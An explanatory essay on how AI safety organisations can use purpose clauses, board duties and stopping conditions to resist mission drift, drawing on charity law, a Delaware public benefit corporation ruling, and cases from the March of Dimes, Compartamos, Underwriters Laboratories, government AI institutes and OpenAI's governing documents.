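# Protecting the Mission of an AI Safety Organisation: Purpose Clauses, Guardians and Stopping Conditions

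## What mission protection means and which organisations need it

Mission protection is the use of legal and organisational rules to keep an organisation working on its founding purpose, and to stop the organisation when it can no longer serve that purpose. Charities and their regulators worked out most of these rules long before AI safety organisations existed. AI safety organisations need them for much the same reason as charities do. Their aim is public, but their money comes from foundations, investors and companies that may come to want something else. Some of these organisations study how to keep advanced AI systems under human control. Others look for dangerous abilities in the models of developers, the companies that build frontier AI. A few are developers themselves, and promised at their founding to build the technology carefully.

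### Which texts bind

An organisation usually describes its aim in several places, and these texts differ greatly in legal force. The mission is the aim as staff and donors talk about it. The purpose clause, which English lawyers call the objects clause, sets out what the organisation exists to do. It is part of the governing document, the legally binding founding text, such as a certificate of incorporation, articles or a trust deed. A charter is a public statement of principles, though American lawyers also use the word for the certificate of incorporation. A strategy is the current plan for serving the purpose, and management can rewrite it every year.

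Only the governing document binds an organisation by its own force, so a charter is binding only as far as the governing document or a contract makes it so. In *The essential trustee*, the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, tells trustees (the members of a charity's board) to check a doubtful activity against the objects clause rather than a mission statement, whose looser wording can lead them into work that the governing document forbids. American tax law similarly requires an organisation seeking tax exemption as a charity under section 501(c)(3) to limit its purposes in its organising document, according to the IRS (the federal tax authority) page *Organizational test*. An archived text with the same title, *Organizational Test*, says that spoken assurances and promises in other documents are not substitutes. Even with the right wording, a charity qualifies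 only if it also operates exclusively for its exempt purposes, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2012).

OpenAI's founders made nearly the same promise in their certificate of incorporation and their founding announcement, as The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* recounts. The certificate dedicated the corporation's property "irrevocably" to safe AI research and barred private persons from its income and assets. The founders wrote in the announcement that they aimed "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders". A state attorney general can hold directors to the certificate. The announcement does not by itself bind the board, though it might serve as evidence of what donors thought they were paying for.

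### Four kinds of organisation

Four kinds of organisation matter most here: grant-funded research institutes, evaluators (which test developers' models or safeguards), nonprofits that control companies, and public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit.

| | Who owns it | Who appoints the directors | To whom they owe duties | Who supervises it |
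|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research institute | Nobody | The board itself, voting members, or outsiders with a right to designate | The institute and its charitable purpose | State attorney general and IRS; in England and Wales, the Charity Commission |
| Evaluator | Nobody, if a nonprofit; shareholders, if a company | As for the institute, or shareholders | As for the institute, or the company and its shareholders | As for the institute, or shareholders |
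| Nonprofit that controls a company | Nobody owns the nonprofit; the nonprofit and any investors own the company | The nonprofit's board follows the institute's rules; the nonprofit appoints the company's board | Nonprofit directors: the charitable purpose. Company directors: the company and its shareholders | Public officials for the nonprofit; the nonprofit and other shareholders for the company |
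| Delaware PBC | Stockholders | Stockholders, unless the certificate gives another body seats | The company and its stockholders, with a duty to balance three sets of interests | Stockholders |

Nobody owns a charity, so founders who tire of the project cannot recover what they put in. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) denies tax exemption to an organisation whose assets would pass to members or shareholders on dissolution. Under the rules in the California Attorney General's *Guide for Charities*, a board may dissolve the corporation but must pass its assets to another nonprofit with the same or similar purposes. Because a charity has no owner to complain when its work goes wrong, public officials have to do so.

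Directors of a California charity owe it duties of care and loyalty. Care means being as diligent as an ordinarily prudent person, which includes making reasonable inquiries. Loyalty means deciding in the charity's interest and not seeking to profit from its resources. The Charity Commission lists six duties for English trustees: to carry out the charity's purposes and no others, to obey its governing document and the law, to act in its best interests, to manage its resources responsibly, to use reasonable care and skill, and to keep the charity accountable. Trustees who spend money on the wrong purposes may have to repay it themselves. A trustee appointed by an outside body has the same duties as the others and must act solely for the charity, so a foundation that appoints a trustee has no legal claim to that trustee's vote.

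An evaluator differs from a research institute more in its customers than in its legal form. It may sell its services to the companies whose products it evaluates, and the ordinary rules on conflicts of interest cover that.

When a nonprofit controls a company, each has its own board, and the two boards have different duties. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a *Harvard Law Review* chapter, reports that OpenAI moved to this structure because it needed more capital for its research. The Charity Commission describes the same tension between duties in the more ordinary case of a charity with a trading subsidiary. The subsidiary, unlike the charity, exists to generate income. Anyone who sits on both boards has a conflict of interest, and if the subsidiary starts to fail, the charity must not bail it out.

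The PBC needs the most care, partly because California also uses the name "public benefit corporation" for its standard charitable corporation, which is a nonprofit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* creates a for-profit company whose certificate must name at least one specific public benefit. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The intended beneficiaries have no claim on the directors. Only stockholders who hold enough shares (generally 2%) can sue over the balance. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders unless its certificate or bylaws require publication. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a law firm's note, reports that nearly two dozen PBCs trade publicly or plan to. The AI developer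 Anthropic is a PBC, and a trust has the right to elect part of its board.

Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of PBC directors on 29 July 2026. The case, described in the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students to pay for their studies. MPower was running short of cash, and a committee of independent directors accepted a rescue from two existing lenders. The lenders could convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last financing round in 2021. Conversion would have raised their holding from about 25% to about 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee had not searched enough for a better offer. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available, a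 rule known as the Revlon doctrine after a 1986 case. The court held that this rule cannot govern PBC directors, because the statute requires them to balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests, and it dismissed the claims. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, explains that a statutory safe harbour protected the directors. Under it, directors are deemed to have done their duty if their decision was informed, disinterested and one that at least some sensible people would approve.

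Under the ruling, a PBC board may turn down the highest bidder to protect its purpose, and the court will probably leave that choice alone. But the same deference would protect a board that gave the purpose little weight. Cooley points out that MPower's directors won because the plaintiffs never alleged a failure to balance, not because the record showed that the board had balanced anything. The rescue terms also let the lenders name a majority of the board and veto changes to the certificate. Creditors can therefore take control of a mission-driven company in financial trouble even if its purpose clause stays the same.

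### An example evaluator

The example evaluator is an invented nonprofit with 30 staff and a yearly budget of $9 million. One foundation gives it $4 million, developers pay it $2.25 million to test their models, and the remaining $2.75 million comes from small grants.

The foundation therefore covers 44% of the budget and the developers 25%. The evaluator spends $300,000 a year per member of staff, all costs included, so it could keep 16 people without the foundation's money, or 22 without the developers' contracts. If it lost those contracts, it might also lose access to the models it exists to test. The Charity Commission advises charities to avoid relying on a single source of income, but the example evaluator has several sources and could still lose nearly half its staff if the foundation withdrew its funding.

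### Conflict, leadership failure and drift

A conflict of interest is a personal, financial or institutional interest that could bias a decision-maker's judgement, as when a director of the example evaluator owns shares in a developer whose model is under test. Factions that each claim to serve the mission can also come into conflict. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, the board took him back within days, and most of the directors who had voted him out lost their seats. One of those directors later said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. The staff's ability to leave decided the outcome, and the purpose clause played little part in it.

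Leadership can fail without a competing interest or a dispute. Suppose the example evaluator's chief executive, under deadline pressure, signs off test results without the second review that the evaluator's procedure requires. She gains nothing by it, and the work is still within the evaluator's purpose. The board admires her and does not question her. The Charity Commission counts simple deference like this as a breach of trustees' duties, and in a news story it traces serious concerns about charities, "time and time again", to weak governance.

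Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organisation's activities away from its stated purpose that nobody with authority to change the purpose has openly approved. It tends to happen in steps that each look reasonable. The Charity Commission's *Charity purposes and rules* gives the example of a charity that applies for a grant it must spend on activities outside its purposes. At the example evaluator, drift might start with a contract to measure how useful a developer's chatbot is to customers. The contract pays well, the developer renews it, and the evaluator hires people for it. After four years, half the staff test product quality, and the board has never voted on the change.

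The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments. In their model, a bidder offers shareholders a higher price because it plans to drop the company's costly commitments. Each shareholder has too few votes to feel responsible for the result, and sells. Boards that want to stay in control anticipate such bids and drop the commitments first. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the pressure on AI companies instead to employees and business partners with a stake in future profits. Neither version exactly fits a nonprofit evaluator, which has no shares to bid for. Its drift is more likely to come through grants and contracts.

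Distinguishing these dangers is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. The director with shares can leave the room during the vote, but that does not help if the chief executive skips reviews. If the chief executive is replaced, the successor will probably still renew the chatbot contract.

### When a change of purpose is legitimate

Purposes go out of date, and a board that never revisits them is also failing. The Charity Commission tells trustees to review their objects from time to time and to consider how to change them if they no longer work. Many English charities that once handed out food, clothing or fuel decided that cash or vouchers met the need better, and updated their objects. Others widened the area they serve when too few people in the original area still needed help. Most charities need the Commission's permission for such a change, and they usually cannot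 replace their objects altogether.

A deliberate change of mission differs from drift in how it is decided, though the work may move just as far. If the example evaluator's board had concluded that product testing served the public, amended the purpose clause by the proper procedure and told its funders, the chatbot contracts would not be drift. A change of strategy doesn't require amending the clause. For example, an evaluator set up to test models for dangerous abilities can replace its cyber tests with biological ones under the same clause.

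A drawback of this definition is that it excludes bad changes that a board openly approves, even when board members owe their seats to whoever wanted the change. Critics who accuse OpenAI of selling out its social mission by turning commercial often use "drift" more loosely, to include changes that the company announced and its board approved. Under the stricter definition, they have to argue either that the new purpose is worse or that the board had no right to adopt it, and these arguments require different evidence.

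### What a stopping condition can require

A stopping condition is a rule, written in advance, that names an event and the response that must follow it. The event, or the measurement that reveals it, is called the trigger. There are four possible responses.

A pause suspends some or all of the work while somebody finds out what has gone wrong. It is the easiest response to reverse, but it is expensive. If the example evaluator stopped all testing for three months and kept its staff and other spending, it would spend $2.25 million, as much as developers pay it in a year. A change of leaders removes the chief executive or directors and leaves the programme in place, which suits leadership failure better than drift. In a handover, another organisation with a similar purpose takes over the work, together with whatever data, staff and money it needs. This makes sense when the purpose is still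 worth serving but the present organisation cannot be trusted with it. Closure ends the organisation because its work is finished, obsolete or harmful.

The Charity Commission says that trustees sometimes need to consider a merger, or spending everything and closing the charity, and that a charity's best interests do not include "preserving it for its own sake". Boards tend to treat closure as defeat, but the law does not. Handover and closure take longer to arrange than a pause or a change of chief executive. The California Attorney General's *Nonprofit Transactions Requiring Notice Or Attorney General Approval* covers dissolution, merger and the disposal of substantially all assets, so a California board has to deal with the attorney general's office before it can carry them out. It does not list a pause or a change of chief executive, and a board can order either the same day.

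## How nonprofits and public bodies have drifted from their purposes

The example evaluator drifted into product testing one contract at a time, and its board never voted on the change. Sociologists and economists described this kind of drift in political parties, public agencies and charities long before AI evaluators existed. They attribute it to different pressures, and one organisation can face several of them at once.

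### How drift happens

Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, studied Europe's socialist parties, which preached equality but came to be run by a few officials. In his 1911 book *Political Parties* he argued that a mass party cannot campaign without full-time organisers, a treasury and newspapers. The people who run these gain skills that ordinary members lack, and their livelihoods come to depend on the party. They grow cautious, because a general strike might provoke the state into crushing everything they have built. They come to treat the party's survival as the goal and put off the revolution it once promised.

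In a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, the American sociologist Robert Merton described how rules can displace the purpose they were meant to serve. An organisation adopts rules because they serve its purpose, then trains and promotes people for following them, until staff follow the rules even when doing so defeats the purpose. He called this the displacement of goals. An evaluator that judges its staff by the number of tests they complete may find them choosing tests that are easy to complete, even though everyone there still cares about safety.

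Outsiders can also change an organisation from within. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and develop a poor region. To win the local allies it needed, the TVA handed its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges, which worked closely with a lobby of better-off farmers. In his 1949 book *TVA and the Grass Roots*, Philip Selznick called this co-optation, which means bringing possible opponents into an organisation's decision-making to remove a threat. The TVA kept local support for its electricity programme. In exchange, the colleges' allies inside the authority steered its farm work towards wealthier farmers, turned it against other federal agencies that helped poorer farmers, and got it to abandon its policy of keeping wide belts of public land around its reservoirs.

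Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued more generally in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that a supplier gains influence over an organisation if it is free to withhold something the organisation badly needs and cannot get elsewhere. The supplier need not threaten anyone, because managers learn to anticipate its wishes. By this reasoning, the developers who pay the example evaluator may have more influence than their quarter of the budget suggests, since only they can give access to their models.

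Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh*, propose a U-shaped relationship between an organisation's money and its mission drift. An organisation with very little money changes its core activities to please its funders, and one with plenty to spare changes them because nobody disciplines its experiments. In their account, an organisation with about as much as it needs has the least reason and means to drift. They illustrate the theory with examples such as America Online using its inflated shares to buy Time Warner, but do not test it on data.

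The economist Burton Weisbrod worried about nonprofits' commercial income. His 2004 article *The Pitfalls of Profits* is part of the research on nonprofits' commercial activities. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* says that Hart and Zingales built on this research in their theory of amoral drift. Nonprofits that start selling something usually do so to pay for their mission. Their managers then learn what customers want, hire people who can provide it, and begin to compare activities by how much money they bring in. Work that earns nothing starts to look like a cost, even though it may be the reason the nonprofit exists.

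### When a change counts as drift

Grimes and his co-authors define drift as a perceived gap between what an organisation does and what outside audiences take it to stand for. Those audiences judge separately whether the organisation is still authentic and whether it is responding to a changed world. A change looks less like a betrayal when leaders visibly planned it than when it seems to have happened to them. A change to the core of the work looks more responsive than a peripheral one. Drift may therefore help an organisation as well as harm it, and the theory treats some drift as useful adaptation.

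*Anchors Aweigh?* (Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz, 2020) replied that researchers must work out what a mission is before they can theorise drift, and that the theory wrongly assumes each organisation has a single guiding purpose. This objection is strong for bodies like the TVA, which had several purposes from the start. Such a body can shift effort from one purpose to another without departing from any of them, though the shift may disappoint somebody.

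Perception is also a poor test of drift for a board that wants to protect a purpose. An organisation with good publicity could drift for years unnoticed, and a proper, open change could look like betrayal to people who liked the old work. It is still better to test whether people with the authority to approve a change did so openly, and this section applies that test to five cases: a polio charity, a microlender, a product tester and two government institutes.

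### The March of Dimes after the polio vaccine

President Franklin Roosevelt, who had lost the use of his legs to an illness diagnosed as polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. His former law partner, Basil O'Connor, ran it. Most Americans knew it by the name of its fundraising drive, the March of Dimes. By 1955 it had spent about $233 million on patient care and had also paid for Jonas Salk's vaccine research and the 1954 field trial. On 12 April 1955 the scientists who evaluated the trial announced that the vaccine worked. American polio cases fell from nearly 58,000 in 1952 to about 5,500 in 1957.

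O'Connor's foundation now had a national network of volunteers and a famous name, but polio was disappearing. In 1958 the foundation dropped "infantile paralysis" from its name and announced that it would take on birth defects, arthritis and viral diseases. Birth defects soon became its main work. It hired Virginia Apgar, the doctor who devised the standard score for a newborn's condition, and in later decades it campaigned for newborn screening and against premature birth.

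In 1958 the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis turned from polio to birth defects. It could have closed instead, as some charities do after success. Michels would have expected it to continue, since the people who chose the new purpose had jobs that depended on finding one. But the leadership made the change openly, and the old purpose was close to fulfilled, so it was not drift in the sense used here. The sociologist David Sills, who studied the foundation's volunteers in his 1957 book *The Volunteers*, had already concluded that they would follow it to another cause. Defenders of the change can argue that a volunteer network takes decades to build, and that closing this one would have wasted something that could still help sick children. A sceptic may still ask whether anyone starting afresh in 1958 would have chosen birth defects, or would have needed this organisation to work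 on them.

### Compartamos, from charity to stock exchange

Compartamos began in 1990 as a Mexican nonprofit that made very small loans to poor women, mostly in the countryside. In its first decade it received $4.3 million in grants and cheap loans, including $2 million from CGAP, a development group that promotes financial services for the poor (CGAP 2007). By 2000 Compartamos had 60,000 borrowers and wanted to grow faster than donors would fund. The nonprofit and other investors therefore set up a for-profit finance company, which took over the lending. The other investors included the international nonprofit ACCION; the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm; and Compartamos's own directors and managers. Together, the nonprofit and the other investors paid about $6 million for their shares.

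The company started issuing bonds in 2002, obtained a banking licence in 2006 and had 616,000 borrowers by the end of that year. In 2005 it charged borrowers interest equal to about 86% of the average loan balance, and tax raised their bill by roughly another 15%. The return on shareholders' equity averaged 53% a year, and the company put more than 80% of its profit back into lending.

On 20 April 2007 the owners of Compartamos sold about 30% of the bank's shares on the Mexican stock exchange for some $450 million. LatinFinance gives $467 million, which includes extra shares sold to meet demand. The bank issued no new shares, so the sale brought it no money to lend. About five eighths of the proceeds went to the Compartamos nonprofit, ACCION and the IFC. Private shareholders took more than $150 million and kept shares worth about $300 million. One of them, the founder Avalos, had invested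 $250,000 of borrowed money in 2000. Latin America Bureau's *Compartamos From Nonprofit to Profit* reports that his stake grew to $100 million. He sold a quarter of it and used the money to fund nonprofits.

CGAP concluded that donors' money had not made private investors rich. The grants went to the nonprofits, which bought shares and kept the gains, and the private shareholders had paid for their own stakes. CGAP was judging a project that it had backed, but it owned no shares and made nothing on the sale. It found the size of the profits harder to defend. Part of the share price came from fund managers' demand for Mexican shares, few of which were on offer, but the rest depended on earnings from borrowers' interest payments. Salmon (2007), in *Outsize Returns From Investing in Microfinance*, read CGAP's report as an admission that the profits had come at the expense of the poor. Lewis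 (2007), the head of another microfinance organisation, asked in *What Would Leland Stanford Do?* why the managers had not cut interest rates once revenue exceeded what they needed, even allowing for expansion.

Before the sale, the nonprofit held 39.2% of Compartamos, ACCION's investment fund 18.1% and the IFC 10.6%. Owners with a public purpose thus had 67.9% of the shares, which on a simple count was enough to insist on cheaper loans, so the shareholdings do not support blaming the private investors. The move to a for-profit company was also made openly. CGAP says that everyone involved, including donors, had wanted rapid growth from the early years and expected it to require a commercial company. If Compartamos drifted, it did so in what it charged. Its high profits paid for growth, which made them easy to excuse.

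Defenders of Compartamos point mainly to the number of people it reached. CGAP calculated that grants had cost donors about $10 for each active borrower by the end of 2006, and thought it evident that Compartamos could not have served 600,000 people without going commercial. Other lenders to Mexico's poor, including nonprofits, also charged very high rates. By 2023 the bank had more than 2.7 million clients, according to the *Banco Compartamos Social Bond Framework Second-Party Opinion* (2023), a review of the bank's plan for issuing bonds. The sale does not seem to have pushed prices up, at least at first. The Center for Global Development cites a reported yield of 72.8%, alongside loan losses for 2009. These figures show that many people wanted the loans, but not how much better off borrowers would have been at a lower price.

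The share sale brought in owners with no public purpose. CGAP reports that mainstream fund managers and other commercial investors bought most of the shares, and asks whether the bank would find it harder to put its clients before its shareholders. MFTransparency's *Microfinance Experts Criticize Mexican Bank* (2008) describes critics at a 2008 microcredit conference who wanted local banks and nonprofits to do such lending instead.

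### What average loan size can and cannot show

Compartamos is an extreme case. In *Microfinance mission drift?*, Mersland and Strøm (2010) looked for drift across the industry, using rating agencies' data on 379 lenders in 74 countries from 1998 to 2008. Their main measure was average loan size, the total lent divided by the number of borrowers and adjusted for purchasing power. Poorer people tend to borrow less, so a lender's average should rise if it leaves them for better-off customers.

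The average loan was smaller in 2007 than in 1999, although income per head in developing countries nearly doubled over the period. Older lenders did not make larger loans than younger ones. Group lending and rural lending, which both tend to reach poorer people, increased. The only sign of drift was a weaker stated preference for lending to women.

Within this steady picture, loans were larger where lenders made more profit per borrower, and larger still where they spent more per borrower. Mersland and Strøm estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in profit per borrower increased the average loan by about 54%, and that the same rise in cost increased it by about 85%. They concluded that inefficient lenders are the most likely to drift. If one leaves out deposits and risk, the model behind this reduces to a short formula:

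average loan = (profit per borrower + cost per borrower) ÷ interest margin

Suppose a lender spends $60 a year on each borrower, seeks no profit and earns a margin of 30% on what it lends. Its loans must average $200 to cover its costs. If its costs rise to $90 per borrower, its loans must average $300, and people who need only a small loan lose out. The lender could instead cover the higher cost by doubling its margin to 60% and making loans of $150. Average loan size would then fall, as if the lender were reaching poorer people, but borrowers would pay twice as much for every dollar borrowed.

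Average loan size can show that a lender is moving to richer customers, but not that it is overcharging the poor customers it keeps, as critics accused Compartamos of doing. It can also rise without any mission drift, because borrowers whose businesses prosper take out larger loans. Armendáriz and Szafarz, who write on drift in microfinance, adopt the link between loan size and poverty only "for the sake of argument".

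The sample has limits too. Lenders usually sought a rating to attract outside money, and most supplied only about four years of data, while drift may take a decade. Mersland and Strøm also left lenders that had converted from nonprofit to for-profit for later research, so their result can't establish whether conversion itself causes drift. It is still evidence against the belief that charities normally drift once they learn to cover their costs.

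### Underwriters Laboratories, from nonprofit tester to listed company

William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded what became Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago in 1894, with backing from insurers who were paying for fires caused by new electrical wiring. The nonprofit wrote safety standards, tested products against them and let manufacturers put its mark on goods that passed. It was funded largely by testing fees from the companies whose products it judged, as an AI evaluator may be.

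In 2012, under its chief executive Keith Williams, the nonprofit Underwriters Laboratories moved its testing and certification business, which by then competed around the world with commercial testing companies, into a for-profit subsidiary. A reorganisation in 2022 left two nonprofits, UL Research Institutes and UL Standards & Engagement, alongside a company called UL Solutions. In April 2024 UL Standards & Engagement sold shares in the company on the New York Stock Exchange at $28 each, raising about $950 million. As with Compartamos, none of the money went to the company, but here a nonprofit received all of it and kept most of the shares and voting power. When nonprofit health insurers converted, regulators often made them hand over the value of their business to a new foundation. Underwriters Laboratories instead kept that value in nonprofit hands by retaining shares.

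The boards took these steps openly, and two nonprofits still pursue the safety purpose, with far more money than before. That money lets them study hazards that no manufacturer would pay to study. But the people who decide whether a product earns the mark now work for a company whose investors expect growth. The corporate structure doesn't show whether the tests are as strict as they were. Finding out would require comparing pass rates, and later failures of approved products, before and after 2012.

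### The British and American AI safety institutes

Rishi Sunak's government launched the UK AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of initial funding. The US Commerce Department set up its own AI Safety Institute at about the same time, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in 2024. Neither institute had its own statute fixing its purpose, so the responsible minister or secretary could redirect it with an announcement.

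Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. His department said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute still tests developers' most capable models, tries to break their safeguards and studies how people might lose control of AI systems. It also funds outside research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their designers intend, and works with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

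The American change went further. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, and on 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under its new remit the centre is the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing. It evaluates models for risks that officials regard as demonstrable, in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and it assesses both American and foreign systems. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek weaker and less secure than American ones. Lutnick also told the centre to resist foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome to American technology companies, a task that has little to do with safety.

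Neither case is drift as defined here, because ministers with authority over the institutes changed their remits in public. In Britain the narrowing left most of the technical work in place, so the change was smaller than the new name suggests. The American centre also kept much of its testing, but it must now promote the industry it examines, and those tasks could conflict if a test result is unfavourable to the industry. Each institute depends almost entirely on the government that sets its purpose. Pfeffer and Salancik would expect such a body to follow its government's priorities, and neither institute has a separate board that could refuse.

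### Early signs, and the trouble with famous cases

Some warning signs recur, though none appears in all four histories. Control or political backing often changed well before the event that drew attention. Compartamos moved its lending into a company seven years before the share sale, and Underwriters Laboratories created its for-profit subsidiary twelve years before the listing, though at the American institute the gap was under five months. Two organisations also changed their names, one dropping "infantile paralysis" in 1958 and the other dropping "safety" in 2025. At Compartamos, growth in the number of borrowers came to be treated as success, while the price they paid for their loans received less attention.

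A board can watch for similar signs. At the example evaluator, these might include a new customer whose contracts need their own staff, an annual report that counts tests but not the dangers they found, or a proposal to broaden the organisation's name. None of these proves drift, since each also accompanies honest growth or an open change of purpose, but they give the board a reason to hold a vote.

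Famous cases of mission drift are a biased sample, so they support only limited conclusions. Writers choose Compartamos for its spectacular profits and seldom write about lenders that took private money and went on as before. Organisations that drifted without anyone noticing are also missing from the record. Suppose, for illustration, that one nonprofit in five drifts, and that 60% of those that drift had earlier taken on a large new source of earned income, compared with 40% of those that stay on course. A study of drifters alone would make the new income look like a common cause. Yet only 27% of all nonprofits with such income would go on to drift, compared with 20% of nonprofits overall, so a board that treated the income as proof of drift would usually be wrong.

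## How to write the purpose clause

A board that suspects the organisation is drifting from its mission needs to compare its work with the purpose clause, and a court will use the same text if the dispute reaches it. Founders should therefore write the clause for readers who did not help draft it and may not share their instincts.

A full purpose clause covers seven things. The end is the change in the world the organisation exists to bring about, and the beneficiaries are the people it should help. The permitted means are the activities it may use to pursue the end. The forbidden activities are those it must refuse even when somebody can argue that they serve the end. A priority rule tells directors what to do when pursuing the purpose would reduce the organisation's income or growth. Definitions fix the meaning of disputed words, such as "safety" and "advanced AI". Finally, the clause should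 name who settles any doubt about its meaning.

Drafters can easily confuse the end with the means. A hospital is a means of treating the sick, but if the articles make running a hospital the purpose, the organisation must run one, as a Los Angeles charity learned in 1977.

### Queen of Angels and its hospital

Queen of Angels Hospital was a nonprofit corporation that had run a hospital since 1927. It got into financial difficulty, and in 1971 its board leased the hospital to a commercial operator for 25 years. The minimum rent was $800,000 a year, rising to $1 million after two years. The board planned to spend much of the rent on new clinics that would treat poor people for free. California's attorney general objected that the charity held its assets mainly to run a hospital.

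The charity had a respectable argument. Its articles listed several purposes, including medical treatment "of every kind and character" and "acts of Christian charity", and a catch-all clause was meant to stop any one purpose from limiting the others. The trial court approved the lease, but the Court of Appeal reversed. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, Kaus wrote for the court that the charity's name described a hospital and that its other purposes assumed one. The articles directed the board to spend hospital revenue on improving the hospital or widening its charitable work, which implied that the hospital would keep operating. They did not mention clinics. The catch-all clause did not help the charity, because the court read it in light of the specific purposes listed before it.

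The charity's own conduct also counted against it. It had run a hospital continuously for 44 years, told the state tax board that it was in the "business of running a hospital", and asked the public for money on that basis. Its existing clinic had always operated inside the hospital.

The court was willing to assume that clinics were a good use of the money, but held that this was irrelevant. It relied on an earlier California case, *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, in which trustees tried to turn a college of osteopathy into an ordinary medical school. The college's articles did not authorise that, however good the medical school might be. Queen of Angels could keep its assets only if it kept its hospital; otherwise they would go to the successors named in its articles. The court also rejected a plan to pay pensions to every elderly sister of the religious order behind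 the hospital, including sisters who had never worked there.

If the example evaluator's articles stated that it exists "to operate a laboratory for testing AI models", the reasoning in Kaus's opinion suggests that its board could add research on safeguards to the laboratory's work, but probably could not close the laboratory and do only research. A founder who cares more about the result the laboratory is meant to achieve than about the laboratory itself should write that result into the articles as the purpose.

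### Breadth and precision

A clause that commits the evaluator "to make AI beneficial" would permit almost anything, including the chatbot contracts that took over half its staff. A clause that commits it "to test language models for the ability to write malicious software" would rule those contracts out, but it would also stop the evaluator from testing whether models can help with biological weapons. The narrower clause would also become useless if developers moved to a different kind of system, a problem polio charities faced once the vaccine worked.

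If a purpose clause is too broad, the board can change the organisation's work without asking anyone's permission, so nobody may notice. If it is too narrow, the board has to change it openly, by amendment or through cy-près, the doctrine that replaces an unworkable charitable purpose with a close one. That can be slow and expensive, and the danger the organisation was founded to reduce may change faster than its articles. Still, an organisation worried about drift should generally prefer a clause that is too narrow, because people can see when the board changes it.

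A drafter can make some parts of the clause more precise than others. The aim and the prohibitions can be precise, because these are the parts a funder or an ambitious chief executive will want to stretch. The methods can stay fairly loose, since nobody can predict what good testing will look like in ten years.

### How OpenAI's wording changed

OpenAI has described its purpose in several documents, which differ in wording and in legal force.

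| Text | End sought | Words on safety | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 certificate | Fund AI technology that will benefit the public | None | Binding until amended |
| 2018 Charter | Ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity | OpenAI will try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" | Binding only through a contract or certificate |
| 2020 certificate | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | OpenAI "may" support efforts to develop it safely | Binding |
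| Tax return for 2022 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | "Safely" | Evidence of purpose |
| Tax return for 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | None | Evidence of purpose |

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it filed with California's attorney general, includes its 2015 certificate. The certificate gives OpenAI's specific purpose as "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". Taken literally, this made OpenAI a funder of research. The certificate also said that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and both "seek to" and "when applicable" left the decision to the board. The word "safe" does not appear in the certificate, although OpenAI told California on the form itself that it wanted "to help the world build safe AI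 technology". The irrevocable dedication of OpenAI's property therefore protected AI work for the public benefit, and safety only so far as the public benefit requires it.

OpenAI rewrote the clause in 2020. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a complaint to California's attorney general from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, quotes the new text. The purpose became "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and the means now included doing research as well as funding it. The word "safely" appeared in the certificate for the first time, in a sentence that begins "The corporation may also". That sentence permits support for safe development but doesn't require it, so a board that never provided any would not breach it, though it might breach the duty to benefit humanity.

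OpenAI dropped the promise to seek to open-source technology from its purpose clause. The petitioners argue that OpenAI broke charity law by using money donated under the old clause for the new purpose. This argument is serious because California law treats a charity's assets as held for its declared purposes. But the old promise was so hedged that OpenAI could argue it had never been obliged to release anything in particular. The petitioners accept that open-source AI raises concerns, and they object mainly to what they see as a profit motive for the change.

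The Charter, published between the two certificates, is more informative than either. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), whose signatories include legal scholars and former OpenAI employees, quotes the Charter's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter allows OpenAI to fulfil its mission by helping others build such systems. In it, OpenAI also says that its primary duty is to humanity and promises to stop competing with a careful rival in some circumstances. OpenAI gave the Charter contractual force for a time. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed a company in its group, put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

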